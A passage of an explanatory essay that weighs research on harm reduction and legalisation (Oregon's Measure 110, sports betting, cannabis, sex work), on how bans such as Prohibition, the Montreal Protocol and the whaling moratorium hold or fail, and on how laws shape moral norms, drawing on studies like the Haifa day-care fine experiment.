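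The main problem is that fentanyl, which had spread across the country from east to west, reached Oregon at almost exactly the same time as decriminalisation. In the western states, deaths involving illicit fentanyl had already risen by 94% between July 2019 and December 2020, according to *It wasn't here, and now it is. It's everywhere*, a study of Oregon's drug supply. Comparing Oregon with eastern states that fentanyl had reached years earlier can make fentanyl's effect look like the effect of decriminalisation.

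Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, tried to separate the effect of Measure 110 from that of fentanyl. They measured fentanyl by its share of the drug samples that police sent to laboratories. In Oregon this share jumped in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. When they didn't adjust for fentanyl, Oregon had 1.83 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than their model predicted, but when they did, it had 0.51 fewer. When they repeated Spencer's analysis with fentanyl included, the effect he had found shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer significant.

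The margin of error for 2021 and 2022 runs from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, so the result doesn't prove that Measure 110 was harmless.

*Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, a newer working paper by Hall and co-authors, challenges the adjustment. It argues that decriminalisation may have changed the fentanyl share by changing what police seized. Suppose police send 100 samples to the laboratory and 20 contain fentanyl. If they then stop seizing half of the other drugs, the laboratory receives 60 samples, 20 of them containing fentanyl, and the share rises from 20% to 33% although there is no more fentanyl on the streets. An analyst who adjusts for that share would wrongly blame fentanyl for some of the deaths caused by decriminalisation.

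Hall and co-authors use other measures of fentanyl and still find that decriminalisation increased deaths. They estimate about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington from 2021 to 2023. The Washington figure is hard to interpret because a court struck down the state's drug possession law in February 2021, but the legislature made possession a misdemeanour that July. If decriminalisation caused deaths there until 2023, it must have been because police kept making far fewer arrests after the penalties returned.

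The Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for decriminalisation, makes the opposite case in *The Truth about Overdose and Drug Decriminalization in Oregon*. It says that overdose deaths followed a similar trend in California, Nevada and Idaho, where possession remained illegal, and that Oregon's deaths began to fall steeply in March 2024, months before the new penalties took effect. Oregon therefore did not need the penalties for deaths to start falling. But overdose deaths were falling across the United States in 2024, so the timing is little evidence of what Measure 110 had done earlier.

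Fentanyl made each act of drug use more dangerous in Oregon, and Measure 110 did not make the drugs safer. These studies did not measure how often people used drugs. Arrests fell sharply, which is a benefit if one counts the harm enforcement does. It is still unclear whether the measure increased deaths. Zoorob and colleagues make a good case that the first estimates were too high, but Hall and co-authors have found a real weakness in their method.

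### Sports betting and cannabis

A licensed bookmaker or cannabis shop earns more when its customers bet or smoke more, so it has a reason to encourage them. The resulting growth is called commercialisation, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind about whether the activity is right. Needle exchanges and supervised injection sites don't have this incentive, because they don't earn more when people inject more.

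Advertisements remind people that they could bet and offer them free credit to start. Prices fall because legal firms can produce on a large scale and don't have to pay staff extra for risking prison. People can also buy more easily, from a high-street shop or on their phones. Someone who thinks gambling is foolish may still bet at half-time if he already has the app and $50 of free credit.

In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from allowing sports betting, and by 2024, 38 states had legalised it. *Growing Health Concern Regarding Gambling Addiction in the Age of Sportsbooks* (Yeola, Allen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal sports wagers grew from $4.9 billion in 2017 to $121.1 billion in 2023, and that almost all of the 2023 wagers were placed online. These figures overstate the growth in betting, because some of those customers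 had previously used illegal bookmakers, whose bets aren't counted.

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) has better evidence that people actually bet more. It tracks households' bank and card transactions as states legalised online betting at different times. Both the number of people betting and the frequency of their bets kept rising after legalisation. The money came largely from savings and investments, not from other kinds of gambling. Households already short of money ran up more credit-card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

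*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used credit records and the same staggered timing. Average credit scores fell by only 0.3% in states that legalised betting, but that average includes everyone who never bets, so it can hide serious losses among those who do. In states with online betting, the likelihood of bankruptcy eventually rose by roughly 25% to 30%, and debt sent to collectors rose by about 8%.

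The harm was greater in states that allowed online betting than in those that allowed it only in person. This is useful evidence about commercialisation because both groups had legalised betting, and so given it whatever approval a law can give, but differed in how easy it was to place a bet. States that allowed online betting may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that convenience caused much of the harm.

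Evidence on problem gambling is less direct. Yeola and colleagues found that Google searches for help with gambling addiction were 23% higher than expected between the court's decision and June 2024. People might search more because they have a problem, or because betting adverts have to carry a helpline number. None of the studies cited here shows that legalisation made the average bet less harmful. A licensed bookmaker is more likely than an illegal one to pay its winners and less likely to threaten its debtors, but it still makes its money from customers' losses.

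Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018 under tighter commercial rules, with plain packaging and strict limits on advertising. In the government's Canadian Cannabis Survey, past-year use rose from 22% of people in 2018 to 26% in 2024. About a quarter of those users took it daily or almost daily, and that share held steady. The survey has no comparison group, and use had been rising before legalisation, so the law may have caused only part of this fairly modest increase.

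*Impacts of recreational cannabis legalization on cannabis use* (Zellers, Ross, Saunders and colleagues, 2023) makes a better comparison, between identical American twins where one lived in a state with legal recreational cannabis and the other did not. The twin in the legal state used cannabis about 20% more often. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so neither can explain the difference. However, a twin who likes cannabis might choose to live where it is legal. In related work, the same research group found no increase in symptoms of cannabis addiction among the twins in legal states.

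Legal cannabis is tested and labelled, which should make each use safer, but firms also sell new products with their own risks. *Edible Cannabis Legalization and Unintentional Poisonings in Children* (Myran, Tanuseputro, Auger and colleagues, 2022) compared Canadian provinces that allowed shops to sell cannabis sweets and baked goods with Quebec, which did not. Hospital admissions of poisoned children rose in all of the provinces after legalisation. They then rose much further in the provinces that allowed edibles, but not in Quebec. Quebec had also legalised cannabis, so keeping one type of product out of shops prevented a good deal of harm.

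The effect on mental illness is more uncertain. In a 2025 study of 13.6 million people in Ontario, Myran and colleagues estimated that the share of new schizophrenia cases associated with cannabis addiction rose from 3.7% before legalisation to 10.3% after it, but the overall rate of new schizophrenia diagnoses stayed stable. Either cannabis was causing more cases while something else caused fewer, or more of the people who would have developed schizophrenia anyway were now heavy users.

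### Sex work in Rhode Island and across countries

In 2003 a court decision made clear that, because of a gap in Rhode Island's prostitution law, selling sex indoors was not a crime, although street prostitution remained illegal. From then until the legislature closed the gap in November 2009, indoor sex work was decriminalised, but the state did not license or inspect it.

*Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution* (Cunningham and Shah, 2018) compared the state with the rest of the country, using difference-in-differences and a synthetic control. The indoor sex market grew, but reported rapes fell by 30% and new cases of gonorrhoea among women fell by over 40%. If decriminalisation caused those falls, the harm per act must have dropped by more than enough to offset the growth in the number of acts.

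The fall could have several causes. Women who are not committing a crime can report a violent client, and working indoors makes it easier to screen clients and work near other people. Some men might also have bought sex instead of committing rape, which would reduce rapes of women outside the trade. The statewide figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The study also covers only one small state, and its comparison with other states can't fully rule out that some other local change caused part of the fall.

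Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2013), in *Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?*, describe two opposing effects that legalisation could have on trafficking. It could reduce trafficking if clients and brothels prefer women who work legally (the substitution effect), and it could increase trafficking if the whole market grows (the scale effect). Suppose a country has 10,000 prostitutes, of whom 10% are trafficked. If legalisation increases the number of prostitutes to 15,000 but reduces the trafficked share to 8%, the number of victims rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

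"Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?" used data on up to 150 countries and found larger reported inflows of trafficked people where prostitution was legal. It concluded that legalisation adds more trafficking by expanding the market than it removes by replacing trafficked workers with legal ones. Its measure of trafficking came from a United Nations index that ranked countries by how often various organisations had named them as destinations between 1996 and 2003. A country with an active press and a competent police force will appear in more reports than one that ignores its victims. Many countries with legal prostitution are also rich, and rich countries attract trafficked workers of all kinds. The study adjusted for income and other differences, but no study can adjust fully for unreported crimes.

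The data also come from different countries at roughly one time, whereas Cunningham and Shah could compare Rhode Island before and after legalisation. The scale effect is plausible, and Rhode Island's growing market supports the idea that legal change can enlarge the trade. But the claim that legalisation increases trafficking is much less certain than the paper's results suggest.

### Why some policies did better than others

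| Policy | Harm per act | Number of acts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe exchange, US | Less HIV; effect on overdoses disputed | Possibly up; not measured directly | HIV down; overdose deaths disputed |
| Supervised injection, Canada | Much lower at the site | No sign of an increase | Perhaps lower nearby; no clear effect across provinces |
| Decriminalised possession, Oregon | Up because of fentanyl | Not measured | Fewer arrests; effect on deaths disputed |
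| Legal sports betting, US | No evidence of a fall | Up a lot | More debt and bankruptcy |
| Legal cannabis, Canada | Tested products, but edibles poisoned more children | Up modestly | Mixed |
| Decriminalised indoor sex work, Rhode Island | Probably down | Up | Reported rape and gonorrhoea down |
| Legal prostitution across countries | Unknown | Probably up | More reported trafficking; weak data |

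Supervised sites have the best record per act because staff respond to potentially fatal overdoses. A clean needle prevents infection but not overdose, and a $100 fine does not change what is in the drug. When fentanyl arrived, overdose became the bigger danger. Oregon's reformers intended Measure 110 to reduce overdoses by connecting drug users with health care, but the state did not expand treatment enough to meet the need.

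The profit motive also explains part of the difference. Sports betting grew fast under firms that earn more from every extra bet, while cannabis use grew more slowly in Canada, where the law restricts advertising. But the sex trade in Rhode Island was commercial too, and it grew while the measured harms fell. Much of the harm in that trade came from violence and disease, which neither the seller nor most clients wanted, so both had reasons to avoid them once the law allowed it. A bookmaker has no such reason to stop its customers losing money. Regulators can limit how much people bet and how firms advertise, but bookmakers will usually resist those limits because they reduce their income.

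## How bans shrink an activity and change what remains

Banning bookmakers would get rid of the firms that resist limits on betting, but it would also leave regulators with nobody to inspect. Most legal sellers of a banned product close, because they have premises, bank accounts and reputations to lose. Those who carry on risk fines, seizures and prison, and they charge customers for the risk. Suppose a smuggler carries 1,000 bottles a trip, and one trip in 20 costs him $10,000 in fines and lost stock. That averages $500 a trip, so he must add 50 cents a bottle to cover it. Some customers give up because the price is higher or sellers are hard to find, and others buy in secret.

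A ban changes the trade that survives it. Nobody tests the product, and a customer poisoned by a bad batch can't easily sue. A supplier whose customer doesn't pay can't sue either, so he may threaten or use violence to collect the debt. Sellers prefer goods that are easy to hide. Cautious people leave the business to those who are willing to break the law. Displacement is the movement of a banned or restricted activity to other places, people or methods.

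### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933 the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but federal law did not ban drinking them. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) cites estimates that prices rose to at least five times their former level. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives increases of more than 700% for beer and 270% for spirits, which is less than four times the old price. The two sources disagree about spirits, but a larger rise for beer makes sense because a lorry full of whisky carries about eight times as much alcohol as one full of beer, so whisky is cheaper to smuggle per drink. Cato says people drank more spirits than before Prohibition, though nobody kept records of illegal sales.

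Economists have to infer how much people drank during Prohibition from things that drinking causes. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years.

Later studies tried to separate Prohibition from other causes and found smaller effects. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by roughly 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Dills, Jacobson and Miron) examined arrests for drunkenness in up to 599 cities. After allowing for taxes, incomes and the number of young people, it found that Prohibition cut these arrests by 20–30% in 1920–22 and had no clear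 effect in 1923–25.

Arrests for drunkenness in 1923–25 were still 36–52% below their average before 1918. But they had been falling since about 1913, so in the model other causes account for most of that drop. Some of those causes were themselves bans. Many states went dry before 1920, and the federal government closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, so the estimate for national Prohibition may understate the total effect of banning alcohol. Dills and colleagues acknowledge that the police could also have changed how strictly they arrested drunks.

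Legal sales after repeal suggest a larger effect. According to Jacks and colleagues, Americans bought only 37% as much alcohol per person in 1934 as in 1910, and did not pass the 1910 level until the 1970s. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* treats this lasting fall as a success for public health. The Depression must explain part of the fall, though cigarette consumption fell by only about 15% between 1929 and 1933. Legal sales figures also exclude alcohol sold by any bootleggers who stayed in business. Prohibition probably reduced drinking a lot at first, and by less once illegal suppliers had organised.

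The alcohol people still drank during Prohibition was more dangerous. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, which manufacturers had to poison to deter drinking. In the mid-1920s the federal government ordered manufacturers to add far more methanol, which is almost impossible to remove by redistilling. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year, but Jacks and colleagues found the methods behind these figures unclear. They studied more than 900 cities, most of which legalised alcohol again at different times while the rest stayed dry. After a city legalised alcohol, deaths from accidents not involving cars fell by 11.6%, equivalent to 3,277 fewer deaths a year across urban America.

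They attribute this to fewer poisonings, which is plausible, since legal drink should, if anything, have led to more drunken falls. But the category also includes unrelated causes such as lightning strikes, and in a longer series for larger cities, the effect was no longer significant by the fourth year. Some of the poisonings happened because the government put more methanol in industrial alcohol, which a ban on drink doesn't require.

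The evidence on whether bans increase violence is mixed. Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, found that murders rose when governments enforced prohibition harder. *Homicide in Chicago from 1890 to 1930* reports that during Prohibition the city's total homicide rate rose by 21% and its non-alcohol-related rate by 11%, while its alcohol-related rate did not change. A total can't rise by more than all of its parts, so these figures must have wide margins of error. Livingston (2016), in *Murder and the black market*, found that state bans reduced homicides at first and had no measurable effect after three years. Owens, who also compared states, found no evidence that driving the trade underground substantially increased violence.

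The studies measure different things. A new law can reduce bar fights by keeping people out of bars, before gangs have formed to supply alcohol. Years of heavy enforcement may then give the remaining dealers more to fight over. Gangsters killed one another during Prohibition, but it is unclear whether Prohibition increased murders in the country as a whole.

A legal trade can have the same problem if its rules are strict enough. In 1893 South Carolina banned private alcohol sales and set up a state monopoly. *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* found that the monopoly's high prices and poor selection encouraged a black market, and that homicides rose.

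### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger one that would use genetic engineering to make more effective germs (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

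Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency founded in 1973, ran much of the work. At its peak the Soviet programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had thought. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty, though Zilinskas says senior Russian officials have since gone back to denying this.

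The treaty didn't cause the Soviet programme. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, before the signing. One motive Zilinskas gives is that Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West and used the military's interest to get support for genetic engineering. The secrecy also predated the treaty. In 1938 Marshal Voroshilov embarrassed the Kremlin by boasting that the country was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons. But the treaty failed to stop the programme, and because the United States had given up its own weapons, the most advanced work passed to a government that was willing to cheat.

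Inspectors might have struggled to prove that Biopreparat was making weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, roughly half of its staff developed new weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes. A tank of anthrax would look the same whether a scientist was growing it for a weapon or to test a vaccine.

In 2022 the treaty's members ended a 21-year deadlock by setting up a working group that could discuss verification again. The group had no final agreement when its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026. Delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the draft's passages on verification mostly set out what future talks should cover, so adopting them would not start any inspections. The group's mandate runs out after a last session on 7–11 December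 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut production of CFCs, and governments later tightened it into a ban. By 2010 the ban had ended almost all legal production worldwide.

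Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that someone was breaking the ban. Their paper, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements of the air to track one of the banned gases. Natural processes remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If the air held 100 units and nobody emitted any more, it should hold 98 a year later. If scientists measure 99, about one unit must have been emitted. Old foam and refrigerators still leak some CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink over time, so they don't easily explain why the gas had been disappearing more slowly since 2013.

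EFCTC, a European industry body, put the extra emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and said they would not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist quoted by the Associated Press (2018), called the source "rogue production" and thought it would threaten the recovery if it continued. These views conflict less than they seem to, because EFCTC was judging emissions at their current level, and illegal producers who go unpunished may expand.

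Researchers later used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were using newly produced CFC-11. The Chinese authorities raided factories and tightened controls, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase. The ban had failed for several years, but air measurements revealed the breach without any factory inspections.

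### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body of governments that sets catch limits for whales, voted to cut all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It had previously regulated whaling through quotas, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) says the rules for setting them had proved deficient, and that this led to the ban.

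The moratorium had gaps from the start. It did not bind governments that formally objected, and Norway used this exemption to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection but kept hunting whales under permits for scientific research. It later left the IWC and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019.

Meanwhile the commission's scientists spent more than eight years working out how many whales people could safely catch. In 1994 the IWC accepted their method, the Revised Management Procedure. But it also wanted a wider scheme with inspectors and observers before it would lift the ban, as the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains. By 2007 talks on this scheme had reached an impasse.

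Some opponents of whaling did not want the scheme to succeed. In 1997, members debated a plan that would have ended research whaling and let Norway and Japan hunt near their coasts under strict quotas. Environmental groups condemned it as the first step back to full-scale commercial whaling, according to EBSCO. A chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations food agency, discusses the possibility that some whaling would be "legitimised" under the scheme. It also reports widespread doubts that anyone could regulate whaling effectively, and a growing view that the hunt is cruel and meets no human need. Someone who thinks every hunt is cruel would object even if the predicted rise in catches never happened.

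Opponents of the moratorium thought the delay was dishonest. In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, Morishita (2013), a Japanese fisheries official, argues that whales are not endangered and that the moratorium is full of contradictions. Many stocks had indeed recovered enough for the IWC's own method to allow some hunting. But a safe quota protects whales only if whalers obey it, so the commission had good reason to want inspectors in place before hunting resumed.

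In the early 1960s whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year. By the early 1980s, before the moratorium, the total had fallen to between 10,000 and 15,000. Since 1990 commercial and research hunts together have killed between a few hundred and about 2,000 a year. The moratorium did not cause the earlier fall, much of which happened because whalers had run out of whales.

Norway, which is outside the ban, sets its own quota and usually kills around 500 minke whales a year, well below that limit. Japan killed more than 600 whales in its last year of research whaling but only about 300 in 2020, after it had left the IWC and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. If demand were strong, both countries would probably have caught more, so opponents of the management scheme may have overestimated how fast a legal hunt would grow. But these figures can't rule out that a scheme open to every country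 would have attracted new whalers.

### When bans hold

These cases suggest five conditions that help a ban work. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| | Alcohol | Biological weapons | CFCs | Whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Visible inputs | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Good substitutes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Weak demand | No | No | Yes, once substitutes existed | Yes |
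| Breaches detectable | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, in the air | Usually |

When an activity has few producers, it is easier to watch them all and negotiate with them. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas anyone with sugar, yeast and a bucket can make alcohol. But having few producers isn't enough by itself. Very few governments could have built a biological weapons programme like Biopreparat, yet the Soviet Union hid it for nearly two decades.

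A ban is easier to enforce when the activity needs visible inputs, because inspectors can look for those instead of the activity itself. A whaling fleet needs ships, crews and somewhere to land tonnes of meat. Biological weapons need laboratories, equipment and germs that a country may also have for medicine, so finding them proves little. Supporters of a ban on AI development would have to identify something that AI development needs and other activities don't.

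Demand for a banned product depends partly on whether a substitute does the same job. Someone who wants a cold refrigerator doesn't care which gas is inside it, so manufacturers could replace CFCs without losing customers. Vegetable and mineral oils replaced whale oil in the same way. But few drinkers considered lemonade an adequate substitute for whisky. The American ban on lawnmowers without a dead man's switch, which Caulkins cited, held because a safer mower cuts the grass just as well.

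Detection matters only if someone can act on it. The scientists who noticed the extra CFC-11 had no power to close factories, and the ban became effective again because China's government had that power. American police found plenty of illegal bars, but closing one did little good if another opened nearby. In the Soviet case, the government that should have enforced the ban was breaking it.

### The case for an imperfect ban

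Most bans meet only some of these conditions, but an imperfect ban can still do more good than a well-run licensing scheme. Annual emissions of CFC-11 peaked at around 350,000 tonnes in the late 1980s. A licensing scheme that cut them by 90% would have seemed a great success, but it would still have allowed 35,000 tonnes a year, nearly three times the extra 13,000 tonnes a year emitted despite the ban in the 2010s. By the break-even rule for bans, a ban that stops 90% of acts reduces total harm unless each remaining act becomes at least ten times as harmful.

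Even alcohol Prohibition may have saved lives overall. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021), Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka compared American counties that allowed alcohol again with those that did not. Infant mortality rose by 4.0% in the counties that went wet and by 4.7% in neighbouring dry counties, where residents presumably crossed the county line to buy drink. In their study of city deaths, they estimated that repeal led to 4,493 more infant deaths and 3,277 fewer accidental deaths a year. On these figures, repeal led to about 1,200 more deaths a year overall.

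That total is uncertain. The infant deaths include both towns and rural areas, but the accident deaths include only towns, so any rural poisonings that repeal prevented are missing. The total also leaves out later deaths from long-term heavy drinking, which would count in Prohibition's favour, and the cost of enforcement and the pleasure people get from drinking, which would count against it. Legal alcohol was also not well regulated after repeal, since states and towns wrote their laws in a hurry and some wanted the tax revenue. If higher taxes or warnings to pregnant women had prevented just over a quarter of the extra infant deaths, repeal would have prevented more of the counted deaths than it caused.

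The argument for an imperfect ban is weakest when a single breach could be catastrophic. The damage from CFC-11 was roughly proportional to the amount emitted, so stopping most of the emissions prevented most of the harm. But if a treaty persuades nine governments out of ten to give up their biological weapons programmes, the tenth can still start an epidemic, and it may have been the most likely of the ten to start one.

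## How a legal rule changes what people think acceptable

Alcohol Prohibition and the Montreal Protocol worked mainly by making the banned products scarcer. But a law can also change what people do by changing what they think is right, or what they expect others to think of them. An expressive effect is a change in attitudes or conduct that comes from what people take a law to mean, apart from its penalties. For example, four Swiss cantons used to fine citizens who didn't vote, usually less than a dollar. When they abolished the duty to vote, turnout fell, although the fine had been too small to explain much of the drop. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, cite this finding as evidence that laws do more than deter. They also cite research showing that American seat-belt laws affected belt use in neighbouring states where those laws did not apply.

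If people vote less once the law stops requiring it, they might also take more drugs once the law stops forbidding it.

### From "permitted" to "approved"

One theory comes from Cass Sunstein, who argued in 1996 that law has an "expressive function". Legislators can use a law to make a statement, and so shift the norms that people enforce on one another through praise and blame. A law against leaving dog mess on the pavement gives passers-by the confidence to complain, even if the police never issue a fine. But legalisation works this way only if people take permission as approval. They might instead think that the government now considers the activity a private matter, or that the ban was doing more harm than good.

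Lawrence Lessig, another American legal scholar, wrote about social meaning, which is what an act conveys to other people in a particular place and time. In one of his examples, duelling, a gentleman who refused a challenge looked like a coward, so threatening to punish him did little good. Some laws instead barred duellists from public office. Because a gentleman had a duty to serve, this gave him an honourable reason to refuse. On this theory, legalising an activity makes it more respectable only if the ban gave it a bad name. Adultery, for example, is legal in most of Europe, but most people still think badly of it.

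Richard McAdams treats a new law as evidence of what voters approve of, because politicians want to be re-elected. Someone who hears that his state has legalised cannabis may conclude that more of his neighbours tolerate it than he had thought. But he should conclude this only if he believes that legislators were responding to public approval. If they wanted tax revenue or emptier prisons, their vote is much weaker evidence of what his neighbours think.

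Finally, some people think they ought to obey the law whatever it is. A ban gives them a reason not to take a drug, and legalisation removes that reason without giving them any reason to approve of the drug. Drug use could therefore rise even if nobody's opinion of it improved.

### Wilson's moral message

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, made the best-known version of the argument about drugs in 1990. He said that drugs are illegal partly because dependency on them is immoral, so legalising them "undercuts, if it does not eliminate altogether, the moral message" (quoted in MacCoun and Reuter 2001, *Philosophical Underpinnings*). He thought this message explained why Americans treated cocaine differently from nicotine, although both are addictive and harmful: "Tobacco shortens one's life, cocaine debases it."

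MacCoun and Reuter classify this as a deontological argument, one that rests on moral duty rather than consequences. But Wilson also seems to predict that fewer people will think cocaine is wrong once it is legal, and researchers can test that.

His comparison with tobacco doesn't fit the prediction well. Cigarettes were legal when MacCoun surveyed Californians, but most of those he asked about smoking still wanted to stop people doing it, so they evidently did not take legality as approval. Americans also seem to have become more hostile to online betting since it became legal, if the polls Lehman cites are right. However, neither example shows what people would have thought under a ban, so Wilson could reply that they would have disapproved even more.

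### A fine for collecting children late

The most famous evidence that a rule can weaken a moral obligation comes from Israeli day-care centres. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if a parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded how many parents were late. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, to be added to the monthly bill. At the start of week 17, the centres abolished the fine without explanation.

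The averages below come from Gneezy and Rustichini's figures for each centre.

| Late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine had gone. Gneezy and Rustichini discuss several explanations.

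One explanation for the rise in lateness is that the fine stopped parents feeling guilty. Before the fine, a late parent was taking advantage of a kind teacher. Afterwards, the parent was buying extra childcare, and 10 shekels was less than a babysitter charged for an hour. This is an expressive effect, because the fine changed what it meant to be late. But it doesn't easily explain why parents kept coming late in the last four weeks, when the fine had been removed and the guilt should have returned. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents also followed a rule of "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that using three social norms to explain three facts may not seem an ideal method.

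Another explanation involves no change in anyone's morals. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were late, so they may have worried that the manager would eventually expel their child. When she announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do. They still believed this after she withdrew the fine, so they kept arriving late.

Parents may also have influenced one another. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for two, so a parent who knows that others will be late has less reason to hurry. Once the fine had made lateness common, this influence alone could have kept it common.

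Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't refute either of the two main explanations, norms and information. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini 2005) was similar but recorded each family separately. Lateness again rose with the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late. If the fine worked by removing guilt, one might expect the biggest change among punctual parents, whom guilt had been holding back. But this isn't decisive, because the parents who were often late may have had the most use for extra time.

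The result doesn't hold for all fines. In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff, not by the cost of lateness. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

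Both of the main explanations for Haifa also fit this result. Parents in Asnières were told that lateness was inconsiderate, so the fine did not look like a price, and they knew the town could impose a harsher penalty. The town did all of this at once, so nobody can tell which part mattered. In online surveys describing the Haifa situation, people also say that a fine would make them late less often, though they may behave differently when stuck in traffic.

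The day-care studies are therefore good evidence that a small penalty can increase the behaviour it punishes, but weaker evidence that it works by making the behaviour more acceptable. A low fine for breaking a safety rule could also lead to more breaches simply by revealing how small the fine is.

### Judging acts on either side of a legal limit

Opinion also affects the law, so if people disapprove of selling alcohol to children and the law forbids it, either could have caused the other. Lane and colleagues addressed this problem by studying laws that set a numerical limit. Selling beer to someone a month before his 18th birthday does about as much harm as selling it to him a month after, so without the law, people should judge the two sales almost identically. If they judge them very differently, the legal limit is the likely cause.

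The researchers gave people in Britain short stories about someone who knew the law and acted just inside or just outside it. In one story, a shopkeeper sold alcohol to a young man known locally as a vandal. Each participant saw only one version of each story and rated the behaviour on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (+1). Some were paid if they chose the same answer as most other participants. Others guessed the most common opinion in an earlier group, whose members had given their own views. The payments encouraged people to report what they thought society accepted.

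| Legal limit | Drop in approval when the act becomes illegal |
|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a minor | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing cash into the country undeclared | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Sex with someone under the age of consent | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Drink-driving | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding on a motorway | 0.27 to 0.78 |

The ranges cover the different groups of participants. Each step on the scale is worth about 0.67, so crossing one of the first three limits typically lowered the average judgement by more than a full step, for example from "somewhat appropriate" to worse than "somewhat inappropriate". Moving a month or two further from the age limits, without crossing them, made almost no difference. Arbitrary limits with no legal force did not produce similar drops. In the published version of *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) report experiments with 7,000 people in Britain,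 the United States and China, and again conclude that laws can influence norms.

The effect was weaker for driving offences, probably because a driver can break the limit by accident and the police can't always measure speed accurately. A driver doing 71 miles an hour in a 70 zone, for example, may only have failed to look at the speedometer. Lane and colleagues think that people judge lawbreakers by what the offence reveals about them. Someone who knowingly sells alcohol to a boy of 17 risks a penalty and a criminal record, so he probably cares less about others than a shopkeeper who waits until the boy is 18. In a further experiment, participants rated people who broke the law as less honest, trustworthy and altruistic.

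This is the best evidence that law can change what people think acceptable, but it doesn't prove Wilson's prediction, because the experiment compares legal and illegal acts while the limit exists. If a country abolished its drinking age, a shopkeeper who sold beer to a 17-year-old would no longer be breaking the law, but people might still object because of the buyer's age. Some participants in the experiment judged even legal acts inappropriate. Repeal could also change people's opinion of the whole activity, which comparing acts on either side of the limit can't detect.

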